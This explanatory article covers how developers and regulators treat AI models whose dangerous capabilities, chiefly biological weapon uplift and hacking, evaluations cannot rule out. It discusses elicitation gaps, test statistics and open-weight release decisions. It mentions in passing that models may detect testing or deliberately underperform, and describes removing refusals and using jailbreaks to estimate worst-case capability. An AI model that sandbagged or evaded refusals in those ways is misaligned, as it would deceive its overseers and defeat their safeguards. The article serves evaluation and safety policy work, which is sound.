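# Presuming AI capability that tests cannot rule out: how the default works in deployment and access decisions

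## What does it mean to presume that a model has a dangerous capability?

A presumption of capability is a rule for handling an AI model when nobody has established whether it can do something dangerous, such as guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon. A developer or regulator who adopts the rule treats the model as if it can until evidence shows that it cannot.

Suppose a company wants to release a new model next month. It has already decided that any model that gives a novice real help towards a biological weapon may be released only with strict protections. The new model answers written questions about virology about as well as specialists do, and it spots mistakes in laboratory protocols. But the biologists the company consulted disagree about whether a beginner using the model would get through the laboratory work. A trial with real beginners in a real laboratory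 would take far longer than a month, so the company has to decide what to do with the model without a test that settles the question. Several developers were in roughly this position in 2025. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, they released models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

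### Tests, thresholds and safeguards

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, here usually something that could cause severe harm. For biological weapons, the most informative test would compare how often people succeed in producing and releasing a weapon with and without the model's help. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes a version in which the participants are determined people with some money and no expertise. Nobody will run this experiment, so testers have to use indirect methods. They can give volunteers laboratory tasks of similar difficulty that involve a safe substitute for the pathogen. They can watch beginners work with a human expert, note where the expert's help matters most, and turn those exchanges into questions for the model. Or they can quiz the model on biology and chemistry, which was the most common method in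 2024.

Developers often start with a comparison, which takes even less work. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains that a new model needs little further study if it scores consistently lower on biology tests than a model already judged safe to release. Otherwise, testers can look for a bottleneck, something that experts believe holds novices back, such as a lack of laboratory skill, and check whether the model removes it. If they find no bottleneck left, they can have novices carry out a simulated version of the core steps of an attack, some with the model and some without. The difference between the two groups' results is the model's uplift.

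A high test score doesn't by itself show that a model has a dangerous capability, because the danger also depends on who uses the model. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from a Washington think tank, explains this using a ladder and a gate. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. The ladder is everything that helps the actor reach that point, including money, training, materials and now the model. A state laboratory starts much higher on the ladder than a novice, so the same model can matter a great deal to one and very little to the other.

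Developers set capability thresholds in advance. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" level in biology when it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a similar actor, such as someone with an undergraduate science degree, but also requires that the weapon have serious potential for catastrophic damage. The two thresholds are nearly the same, though a model could conceivably meet only one of them.

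Safeguards are measures that limit harm from a capable model. Developers filter questions and answers, monitor users, and train the model to refuse dangerous requests. They also protect the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who steals them can undo the refusal training.

An if-then commitment ties the threshold to the safeguards. Carnegie's formula is "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place", and a developer whose safeguards are not ready has to delay. People who disagree about how soon the danger will arrive can accept the same commitment, which is part of its appeal. Those who think the danger is close expect the safeguards to take effect soon, while sceptics expect to pay for little beyond the testing.

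The approach took shape in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic published the first company policy of this type in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write their own. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one, and nine of the twelve policies contained capability thresholds (METR, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). Some commitments have since become less firm. Anthropic (2026) now separates the safeguards it plans to maintain whatever its competitors do from a more ambitious set that it recommends to the whole industry but does not promise to meet alone.

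### Three verdicts, two defaults

This works smoothly as long as someone can tell whether the model has the capability. Testing can end in three verdicts. Evaluators rule a capability out when they show with enough confidence that the model is below the threshold, and rule it in when they show with enough confidence that the model has reached it. When they can do neither, the capability is undetermined, which means that the evidence is inconclusive, not that the model is moderately dangerous.

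Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, treat ruling out a capability as a one-sided statistical test. Let p be the share of attempts at a dangerous task on which the model succeeds, and let p₀ be the safety threshold for that share. Testers run n independent attempts and count k successes. They may conclude that p is below p₀ only if k or fewer successes would be improbable for a model whose success rate is exactly p₀.

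Suppose p₀ is 5 percent, and the testers accept a 5 percent chance of wrongly clearing a model at that line. They can never clear a model with 20 attempts, because one that succeeds 5 percent of the time still fails all 20 with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. They would need 59 attempts, all failures. But four successes in 20 attempts are enough to rule the capability in, since a model at the 5 percent line succeeds that often or more only about 1.6 percent of the time. Zero to three successes leave the capability undetermined. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tools to published evaluations and found that several widely cited negative findings came from tests too small to support the policy claims attached to them.

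The arithmetic covers only the task in the test, which may not be a good stand-in for building a weapon. A model can therefore score very well while its dangerous capability remains undetermined. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but it doesn't have a strong argument from those results that the risk is high.

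A company can also publish many test results without reaching a verdict. Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, distinguishes exploring what a model can do from putting an upper bound on its capabilities. To claim a bound, testers have to give the model harder and harder tasks until it starts to fail, and then argue that the failures are informative about the threshold. Painter, METR's policy director, warns that company reports easily slip into exploration.

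When evaluators have neither ruled a dangerous capability in nor ruled it out, a developer that presumes the capability handles the model as if it had reached the threshold. This default is "dangerous until shown safe". Under the alternative, "safe until shown dangerous", the developer handles the same model as if it were below the threshold. The choice of default makes no difference once evaluators have ruled the capability in or out.

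A company's default can depend on a few words in its policy. In the passage that METR reproduces, Amazon commits to applying safeguards when evaluations "demonstrate" that a model has crossed a threshold. Read literally, this does not require safeguards for a model when evaluations haven't settled the question. By contrast, the rule Anthropic had in force when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 extended stricter protections to any model that the company had not yet determined to be sufficiently far below the threshold. Allowing for such uncertainty was part of the idea from the start. In 2023, METR asked developers to name the observations that would indicate that it "is (or strongly might be)" unsafe to continue.

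Anthropic's wording ("sufficiently far below") also includes a safety margin, which is different from a presumption. Carnegie recommends a buffer of this kind, with safeguards applying once a model seems near the threshold, because most tests set tasks easier than the real one. The buffer lowers the threshold for safeguards. Wherever that threshold is set, a presumption covers the case in which nobody can tell whether the model is above or below it.

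Some other industries routinely place the burden of proof on the builder. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) cites nuclear power, where designers must show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years of operation. Wasil and colleagues want AI developers to make a comparable case to regulators, with an illustrative ceiling of 1 in 100,000 for a major security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons. That case would cover the whole risk, including safeguards, whereas a presumption of capability only determines what to assume about the model. A developer can presume that a model has a dangerous capability and still argue that release is safe because the filters work.

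### Measuring, presuming, deciding

Much confusion comes from failing to distinguish measurements, presumptions and decisions. Suppose a developer finds that a model answered 70 percent of the virology questions correctly. That result is a measurement. If the developer then acts as if the model could coach a novice, that is a presumption, and releasing the model with filters on biology is a decision.

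When a company presumes that its model can help build weapons, it has found only that it could not rule this out. Readers who mistake the presumption for a test result will think the company found that the model has this capability. It is also a mistake to infer from a model's release that tests ruled the capability out, because the release is a decision and not a measurement.

The presumption also does not determine the decision by itself. OpenAI requires safeguards before it gives outside users a model at the High level in biology. At the Critical level, its policy is to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. This level covers models that could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat or could complete the whole production process without human intervention. Developers also differ in how they decide on a response once a model is assigned a level.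 The Frontier Model Forum notes that some list the required safeguards in advance, while others reassess the risk with the safeguards in place.

A company can bind itself by presuming that its model has a dangerous capability, but its competitors will want evidence before they act. Anthropic says that it took precautions when it was unsure whether its models had passed a threshold, and that the same uncertainty left it with a weak case for asking the rest of the industry to act.

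### The highest plausible level

Presuming the maximum capability would be a useless rule if "maximum" meant the worst anyone could imagine. One can imagine that the right prompt would get a recipe for a pandemic out of almost any model, even a phone's autocomplete. Under that rule, every model would be treated the same way regardless of its test results, and OpenAI would have to classify everything it builds as Critical and stop work.

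A developer should presume the highest capability level that is plausible given the evidence. If a small model does worse on every relevant biology test than an older model that was released safely without special safeguards, its highest plausible capability is below the threshold, and the developer has nothing to presume. Suppose instead that the model from the opening example fails badly at the design work a team would need for a new pathogen and cannot run a laboratory by itself. It could still plausibly coach a novice through making a known agent, but if its failures are genuine, the evidence rules out most capabilities beyond that. The developer therefore presumes High rather than Critical.

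The same idea appears in two places in OpenAI's framework. First, OpenAI tracks a category of capability only if it can identify a causal pathway from that capability to severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Second, if a model might be underperforming on purpose, OpenAI lists using a conservative upper bound on the model's results as one option. This bound still depends on the measured score but can be well above it, and competent evaluators can disagree in their judgement of how far above it should be.

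### False alarms and misses

Any rule for acting under uncertainty will sometimes be wrong, and it can be wrong in two ways.

| | The model has the capability | The model lacks the capability |
|---|---|---|
| **The developer treats it as capable** | Warranted precaution | False alarm |
| **The developer treats it as not capable** | Miss | Warranted clearance |

A miss leaves a dangerous model in use with ordinary protections, while a false alarm puts unnecessary restrictions on a harmless one. METR worried about both in 2023, when it asked for evaluations that reliably catch early warning signs without constantly sounding false alarms, and admitted that nobody could be sure of building them. Governments face a similar problem, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evidence dilemma." If they make rules before the evidence is in, the rules may prove unnecessary, but if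 they wait for the evidence, serious harm may happen first.

The columns of the table show whether the model actually has the capability, so a developer with an undetermined model cannot tell at the time which cell it is in, and it may not find out later. An attack can reveal a miss. A false alarm is harder to recognise, because if the safeguards work, there will probably be no attacks whether or not the model is capable.

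A developer who presumes that every undetermined model is dangerous can raise false alarms about those models but can't miss a dangerous one. Presuming that they are all safe has the opposite effect. Reducing both kinds of error requires better tests that leave fewer models undetermined.

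## Why does a low test score not show that a capability is absent?

A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability, because the task was a poor stand-in for the real harm, or because the testers used weak prompts and tools or stopped too early. We cannot tell from the score alone which reason applies. In May 2026, more than 100 scientists, company researchers and officials from 13 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. They concluded that current tests are generally not yet good enough to rule out a given harmful capability.

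Success is much easier to interpret than failure. If a model breaks into a test server, it can break into that server, whatever the testers got wrong elsewhere. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes such a result as a lower bound on what the model can do. One success might be luck, so it shows that the model can do the task, but not that it can do it reliably. Failures only put a likely upper limit on how often the model succeeds under the same conditions, and someone with a better method may later get the same model to succeed.

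### Stand-ins for the real harm

Proxy tasks are the safer or simpler tasks that testers use in place of a real attack. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Declare and Justify* that failure at a proxy task is reassuring only if success at it is necessary for success at the real attack. Suppose a model can't find the mistakes in a laboratory protocol, and testers infer that it couldn't coach a novice through the work. If the novice can skip that step or pay a technician to do it, the inference fails even though the test result was correct.

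Testers also cover only the routes to harm that they have thought of. They often break a dangerous project into component skills and test each one. A model that narrowly fails every test looks safe, but it may get what it is missing from material that a user pastes into the conversation.

Barnett and Thiergart think testers could justify relying on proxy tasks when the worry is human misuse, if the testers understand the routes to harm as well as the attackers do. They see no way yet to justify relying on proxy tasks for an AI system acting on its own, because it might reach the same result by a route no human would take. They propose that regulators require developers to publish the assumptions behind each evaluation and defend them to outside experts.

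### How much better elicitation adds

Even a well-chosen task measures only what testers get the model to do. The elicitation gap is the difference between that and what the model can do with better prompting, tools, computation or training.

In some early tests, there was a very large gap between a model's score and what it could do. In one 2024 case that Barnett and Thiergart describe, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 percent of a set of software flaws in the original test. Other researchers then gave the same model a better scaffold, the software that supplies a model's tools and organises its work. With it, the model exploited 71 percent of the flaws on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of published AI evaluations, METR found in 2024 that on some tasks elicitation made a much larger difference than switching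 to a different version of the model. The models involved are now obsolete, but researchers have since measured the gap on newer models and with more careful designs.

**Computation.** Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and testers usually cap the number that a model may use on each task. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues raised the cap in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). The team, mostly from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), ran six Anthropic and OpenAI models released between May 2025 and March 2026 ten times each on every task in five benchmarks. In half of the runs, the model learned whether each answer was right and could keep submitting new ones, and the researchers generally counted a task as solved if any answer was correct.

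| Benchmark | Usual cap (tokens) | Raised cap (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (clinical reasoning) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

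The two large gains have error margins almost as wide as the gains themselves, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems. The small gains on the two software benchmarks are unsurprising, because the usual caps there were already high. On HealthBench, the models hardly improved with 600 times the usual number of tokens. But when McFadyen and colleagues divided the same tokens among ten separate runs, the share of HealthBench tasks on which at least one run did well rose from 50 to 78 percent. A user would still have to know which of the ten answers to trust. Still, a score that has stopped rising under one way of spending computation may rise again under another.

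The usual token caps on cybersecurity tests hide a good deal of what models can do. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security company Irregular, reports that models solved about 8 percent of the institute's tasks only after the cap was raised from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An average run at the higher cap cost around $10, which an attacker could easily afford. AISI warns that a model with a 5 percent success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30 percent at 50 million, which could be enough to cross a capability threshold. Its samples were large enough to show that scores rise with computation, but too small to determine exact success rates.

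A token cap also understates a model's ability most on long tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that a job a person could do in a minute takes a model thousands of tokens, while an hour's work takes millions. AISI's simulated network attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI also estimated that, with a cap of 2.5 million tokens, the best models complete cyber tasks 80 percent of the time when the tasks would take a skilled person up to roughly 2 hours. With a cap of 50 million, that limit rose to about 14 hours. Serious attacks tend to be long projects, so a tight cap is most misleading about the abilities that worry people.

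*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) kept the tasks fixed and changed the scaffold. Five models each tried 139 questions three times with each of three scaffolds. The questions call for web searches, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The simplest scaffold let the model alternate between thinking and acting, and the other two made it plan first. For Claude Opus 4.7, the choice of scaffold changed accuracy on the harder questions by 28 points when runs spoiled by a software fault were excluded, and by 14 points when those runs were counted as wrong answers. Starace had preregistered a prediction that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds, but on the harder questions Opus gained more from the planning scaffolds than Anthropic's smaller models did. The exact sizes of these effects deserve some caution, because the simplest scaffold had a different web tool from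 the others and all the models ran with their extended reasoning switched off.

Users keep building scaffolds after a model's release, and testers can't include one that nobody has written yet. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), AI systems built the scaffolds automatically. With the best of these scaffolds, GPT-5.4-mini outscored the larger GPT-5.4, which had no scaffold, on all four benchmarks in the study. Improvements can also be cheap. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) reports gains of more than 40 percent on a hacking test for less than $36 of computation.

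Further training can reveal a capability that a low test score missed. Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could, imagining a skilled attacker with millions of dollars to spend on computation. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how they trained the model to stop refusing, and then trained it on biology problems while it used a web browser. On one set of long written questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, so the score didn't measure what it knew. The retrained model scored above the human experts.

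A model may also recognise that it is being tested, or underperform on purpose, so even careful testers may record a score below its real ability.

### Little time and limited access

Evaluators from outside the company often have too little time to do much of this work. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about one week. With three weeks or less, evaluators can usually run existing tests and find obvious problems, but they can't build a scaffold for the particular model or repeat the tests that went wrong.

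They may also have no way to retrain the model or look inside it. If they can only ask questions and read the answers, the result depends heavily on which questions they think to ask. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, each including everything in the level before it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AL1** | Questions and answers, including the model's written reasoning, with versions that lack refusal training and with filters switched off | Topics covered in training, standing instructions to the model, a list of safeguards and how well they perform, brief statements about the company's own tests | At least 20 business days |
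| **AL2** | Retraining on the evaluators' own data, control over how the model selects its words, and the probabilities behind each choice | Detailed descriptions of the company's test methods and of the model's tool settings | At least 20 business days |
| **AL3** | Full view of the model's internal calculations, and retraining towards any goal that the evaluators define | Full internal test reports, the make-up of the training data, the design of the company's scaffolds | More than 20 business days |

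They read the European code as requiring at least AL1. They think companies could offer AL2 today without much risk to company secrets. AL3 is more experimental, and as of January 2026 they knew of no outside evaluators who had tried it on a model with private weights. It also carries the greatest risk of leaks, because someone who can see a model's internal calculations may be able to reconstruct parts of the model.

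Giving evaluators more access to a model should reduce missed capabilities, because retraining can bring out abilities that ordinary questions don't reach. It can also reduce false alarms, since evaluators with more time can check a frightening result before they report it. The level of access helps determine how strongly a failed test suggests that a capability is absent. Failure after a month of retraining is much stronger evidence of absence than failure after a week of questions.

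### What fifty failures prove

Suppose that the testers have chosen a good task and built good tools, and the model fails all 50 of its attempts. If p is again the model's success rate, the chance of 50 failures in a row is (1 − p)⁵⁰. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

So the testers can say with 95 percent confidence that the model succeeds on no more than about 5.8 percent of attempts. But a user can try more often than the testers did. At a success rate of 5.8 percent, the chance that 50 attempts all fail is 5 percent, and the chance that 100 all fail is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 percent. A user who made 100 attempts would therefore have a more than 99 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

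The testers would need to see about 5,800 failures in a row to show, with the same confidence, that the chance of any success in 100 attempts is below 5 percent. At $10 a run, testing a single task would cost about $58,000. A developer could pay this for an automated hacking test, but nobody could run 5,800 laboratory trials with human beginners.

The 5.8 percent is the highest rate that fits the results at this level of confidence, and the true rate may well be zero. The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. Real tests often break both assumptions, sometimes in the model's favour and sometimes against it.

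If the 50 attempts were ten tries at each of five tasks, and the model either always or never succeeds at a given task, the testers have only five independent results. The upper bound then rises to about 45 percent. But a model that lacks essential knowledge will fail the hundredth attempt for the same reason as the first. Models do get stuck like this. On three of the benchmarks that McFadyen and colleagues used, at least 92 percent of the unsolved runs without feedback ended because the model kept giving essentially the same answer. Separate runs may differ more than successive answers within one run, but for a model that is stuck, the 99 percent figure is far too pessimistic.

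Attackers also change their approach when something fails, so their chance of success may rise as they go. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* found that even simply refining the prompts worked better than repeating the same attempt. A bound calculated from identical attempts can therefore be too low for a persistent user.

Finally, one success in 100 attempts is useful only to someone who can recognise it. A hacker can see when a break-in has worked. On Humanity's Last Exam, where a model can't easily check its own answers, letting it answer repeatedly raised its score by 25 points when it was told whether each answer was right, and by 9 points when it wasn't. A novice with 100 laboratory protocols, only one of them correct, would have to run the experiments to find it.

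### Gaps in the range of tests

The calculation above concerns a task that the testers actually set. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, model what happens across a whole range of tests, some of which may be weak or missing. They place danger on a single scale, here from 0 to 10, and write yₜ for the model's true level. The testers report the highest level at which they catch the model succeeding. A function r(u) describes how sensitive the tests are at each level u. The probability that the reported level is no higher than y is then

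F(y) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y to yₜ.

Testers can place a model too low only if every test between the reported level and the true level misses the model's capability. This becomes less likely as the total sensitivity of those tests increases.

If the threshold is at level 5, the model has reached level 10, and the tests have a sensitivity of 0.5 at every level, the sum is 5 × 0.5 = 2.5. The chance that the testers fail to notice that the model has crossed the threshold is then e^(−2.5), or about 8 percent. If the testers run out of money for harder tests, the easier tests still work just as well, but sensitivity might drop to 0.1 above level 6. The sum would then fall to 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9, and the chance of a miss would rise to about 41 percent. If the threshold were well inside the poorly tested range, the chance would exceed 80 percent.

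Bova and colleagues chose the numbers as illustrations, and no one has measured r(u) for a real set of evaluations. Their model also leaves out false alarms and puts every kind of danger on one scale. Still, it explains why a long list of completed tests can be poor evidence. The strength of that evidence depends on how sensitive the tests are between the threshold and the level the AI may have reached. Competition between companies leaves little time to build tests for that range.

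### When a low score is good evidence

Some low scores are still useful evidence. Capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, are simpler than attacks on real networks. Wallace and colleagues accept that doing well on these exercises doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, but they treat poor performance as "a strong indicator" that it lacks skills it would need to carry out attacks by itself. An easier task is a good proxy when it is a necessary step in the harder one, because a model that can't do the easier task probably can't do the harder one either.

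OpenAI relied on this kind of reasoning when it released gpt-oss. After the extra training, the model still fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. OpenAI had already judged another of its models, o3, to be below its High threshold. The trained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of the company's biology tests and did worse on the rest. On separate tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio, the two were about level on average. Letting many copies of gpt-oss vote on each answer didn't help. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that the model had not reached High in biology or cybersecurity even after this training.

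Barnett and Thiergart agreed that misuse tests can reassure in principle, as long as the testers are better than attackers at finding what a model can do. A company has that advantage if it can retrain a model that outsiders can use only through a monitored service. They thought it extremely likely that the evaluations of 2024 fell short of this standard. They also warned that publishing a model's weights leaves testers with little advantage over attackers, which makes gpt-oss a hard case because OpenAI released its weights. OpenAI tested it using its own best training methods and a budget that few attackers could match. The results are reasonable evidence of what attackers could do in 2025, but weaker evidence of what they could do with the same weights and later tools.

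Tests that vary the amount of computation also give some support to the idea that weak models are easier to judge. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models that McFadyen and colleagues tested stopped improving fairly early as the computation budget grew, while the newer ones generally kept improving. In AISI's simulated network attack, the oldest of five models levelled off at a low score, apparently because it had reached the limit of its ability.

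But a small model isn't necessarily a clearly weak one. The score of Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest Anthropic model in Starace's experiment, varied by 23 points on the easier questions depending on its scaffold. A developer who argues that a model is too weak to cause harm therefore needs its score to be further below the threshold than better elicitation could plausibly raise it. Recent gains of 10 to 30 points on general benchmarks suggest that a score just below the threshold is not enough. The argument is much stronger if the model still fails the necessary early steps after retraining, with good tools, and with several ways of using a large amount of computation.

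## How is the highest plausible capability estimated?

To decide whether a low score is low enough, a developer has to estimate how much higher the model's real ability might be. No method gives a guaranteed answer. In its first policy, in September 2023, Anthropic conceded that nobody could yet put a true upper bound on what a generative model can do. Developers therefore use approximations, often several at once.

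### Safety margins

A developer that uses a safety margin acts before a model reaches the threshold. Anthropic's 2023 policy defined its margin in effective compute, which counts better training methods as extra computing power. The company promised to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and aimed to make the tests trigger at a sixth of the amount at which it expected real danger.

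Suppose the danger begins at 600 units and the company tests the model after every fourfold increase. With a sixfold buffer, the tests trigger at 100 units. A model at 99 units passes, then triggers the next test at 396. That is still below 600, so training can continue for a while as the company studies the result. With only a threefold buffer, the tests would trigger at 200, and a model could pass at 199 and reach 796 before anyone tested it again. The buffer therefore has to be larger than the gap between tests.

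Anthropic also allowed for improvements made after training. It counted a model as dangerous if further work, at less than 1 percent of the original training cost, could make it so. If a test triggered before stronger safeguards were ready, the company would pause training and check whether the test had been too cautious. If the model had already passed the danger level, Anthropic would lock down the weights and consider deleting them.

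To use a sixfold margin of effective compute, testers have to predict how much effective compute will make a future model dangerous, and assume that its abilities will grow smoothly until then. In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that its techniques could not confidently predict this margin. In one domain, it had relied on observation and rough estimates rather than tests explicitly designed to establish the margin. The company thought the risk was minimal while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but said that it might need quantitative predictions later.

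By May 2025, Anthropic was using the fourfold increase to decide when a model needed full testing. To keep its ordinary safeguards for that model, the company then had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold without surprising advances in the techniques available to a moderately resourced group. This standard reflects what testers know more realistically than a number does, but outsiders will find it harder to check.

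### Early-warning levels

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines critical capability levels, the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by a route the company has identified. For each one, the company sets a lower alert threshold, meant to flag a model that might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. The framework does not fix the distance between the two. The alert can depend on test scores, expert opinion and other information. Testers also try to give the model the tools and computation that later users are likely to have.

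When a model sets off the alert, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level and prepares a response, usually stronger safeguards. But if staff judge that the model is still far from the critical level and the risks are acceptable, they may adjust the alert threshold instead.

The method fails if a model jumps from below the alert to above the critical level between two assessments. Google says it may test more often, or adjust the alerts, if progress speeds up. Adjusting alerts can be useful, since some will go off too early and would otherwise keep causing false alarms. But an outsider who learns only that Google has raised an alert threshold can't tell whether the company has learned something or relaxed its standards. The first version of the framework was similarly flexible. If a model reached a warning level before safeguards were ready, Google DeepMind would either pause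 further work or take other steps, such as designing more precise tests.

In April 2026, Google added tracked capability levels, which are also below the critical ones but are not alerts. A model at a tracked level could already cause significant harm, though less than at a critical level, and Google applies safeguards in proportion.

Google tests cautiously for most dangers because attackers may work harder than its own testers to bring out a model's abilities. But when it assesses whether a model can speed up AI research, it may also use its own staff's progress as evidence, because it doesn't expect anyone to work much harder than Google at using AI for that purpose.

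### Generous scoring

A developer can also raise the measured score, for instance by testing a version of the model that does not refuse requests. Anthropic's 2025 policy required this because attackers might steal a model or find a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past its refusal training. Wallace and colleagues used a version of OpenAI's o3 without refusals to estimate the most help an attacker could get from the model by jailbreaking it or splitting a dangerous request into harmless-looking parts.

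Testing a model with its refusals removed works only if the removal leaves its abilities intact. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss's refusals fell to nearly zero while its general abilities held up. For a model that stays on the company's servers, the score may still be too high, because a real attacker would also have to avoid filters and monitoring.

Another generous rule counts a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. With 12 independent attempts, a success rate of 10 percent becomes a score of about 72 percent. The better number depends on the attacker. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 percent of a set of professional-level hacking challenges. A well-funded attacker searching published code for flaws in private could make that many attempts. Needing so many would probably deter someone trying to stay hidden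 on a live network.

Comparisons with people can also mislead. If a model gets 12 attempts and the human experts get one, the model may appear to match them when it doesn't.

Developers don't always apply these rules, even when they intend to. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques such as taking the best of several answers or prompting the model to reason step by step. The company thought the risk that it had greatly underestimated the model's capability was low.

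### When the weights will be public

A company that runs a model on its own servers can respond to a bad estimate by adding filters, banning users or withdrawing the model. Once it publishes the weights, it can't recall the copies. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the biosecurity researcher Steph Guerra reports that her team found it trivial and cheap to remove the safeguards from the open-weight models it tested. Later tools may also make the same weights more capable, so the developer needs to estimate the highest capability that anyone could plausibly get from the model for as long as copies exist.

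Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to estimate its highest plausible capability by testing a strengthened version. Developers of earlier open-weight models had reported how often their models refused harmful requests, which reveals little about a model whose refusals an attacker can remove. OpenAI asked whether an attacker could raise gpt-oss to the High threshold and whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. Wallace and colleagues therefore compared the strengthened model with three other open-weight models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with o3.

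The strengthened gpt-oss fell short of o3 overall. In simulated networks, neither model completed an attack without hints, and the other methods the researchers tried for raising hacking scores added at most four points. In biology, the strengthened gpt-oss was generally the best of the open models. Without web browsing, though, an open rival performed at or near the level of the version OpenAI planned to release on most tests. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little to the biological capabilities already available but would not significantly advance the frontier. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

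The comparison with other open models was probably unfavourable to gpt-oss, because the researchers did not strengthen its rivals in the same way. Attackers may therefore already have had access to more capability than the rivals' scores suggested. The comparison with o3 depends on OpenAI's earlier judgement that o3 was below High. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledged that their training data were limited and their tools fairly simple, so a determined attacker might get further.

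They warned against relying only on comparisons with existing open models. If each new release scores three points higher than the last, ten releases raise the level by 30 points, although no single release looks important, so a developer also has to compare the model with a fixed threshold.

Few developers have tested open-weight models with these risks in mind. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposed four approaches suited to such models and reviewed 37 model families released from 2025 through April 2026. One family met all four, and most met none.

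Governments have done some of the testing of leading open-weight models in 2026. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model's cyber capabilities on a par with those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. But CAISI finished on July 8, three weeks after Z.ai published the weights, so its findings could not affect the release.

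UK AISI and CAISI (2026) tested the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on July 16, with the weights due by July 27. In a simulated network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The agencies concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. On 41 separate tasks, the leading US models achieved full exploits on 20 and Kimi K3 on none, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

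The simulated network had no active defenders, so the first result may overstate how well Kimi K3 would do against a real company. But it may still underestimate the model's highest plausible capability, because people can keep improving the tools they use with the weights.

### Forecasts and expert judgement

Developers can also estimate a new model's capability from models they have already tested. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, a model needed full testing only if it was notably more capable than the last fully tested one, or if six months of improvements in elicitation had accumulated. Otherwise, the earlier assessment still applied. Google also compares each new version with the last one it fully assessed. Using a fixed baseline prevents many small upgrades from adding up to a large one unnoticed.

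A forecaster can extend the trend in earlier models' scores to the next model. If three successive models scored 25, 33 and 41 percent on a test, the next might score about 49 percent. If earlier forecasts were wrong by up to five points, the top of the range is 54 percent. This assumes that the next improvement will resemble the previous ones, but a new training method could easily break the pattern.

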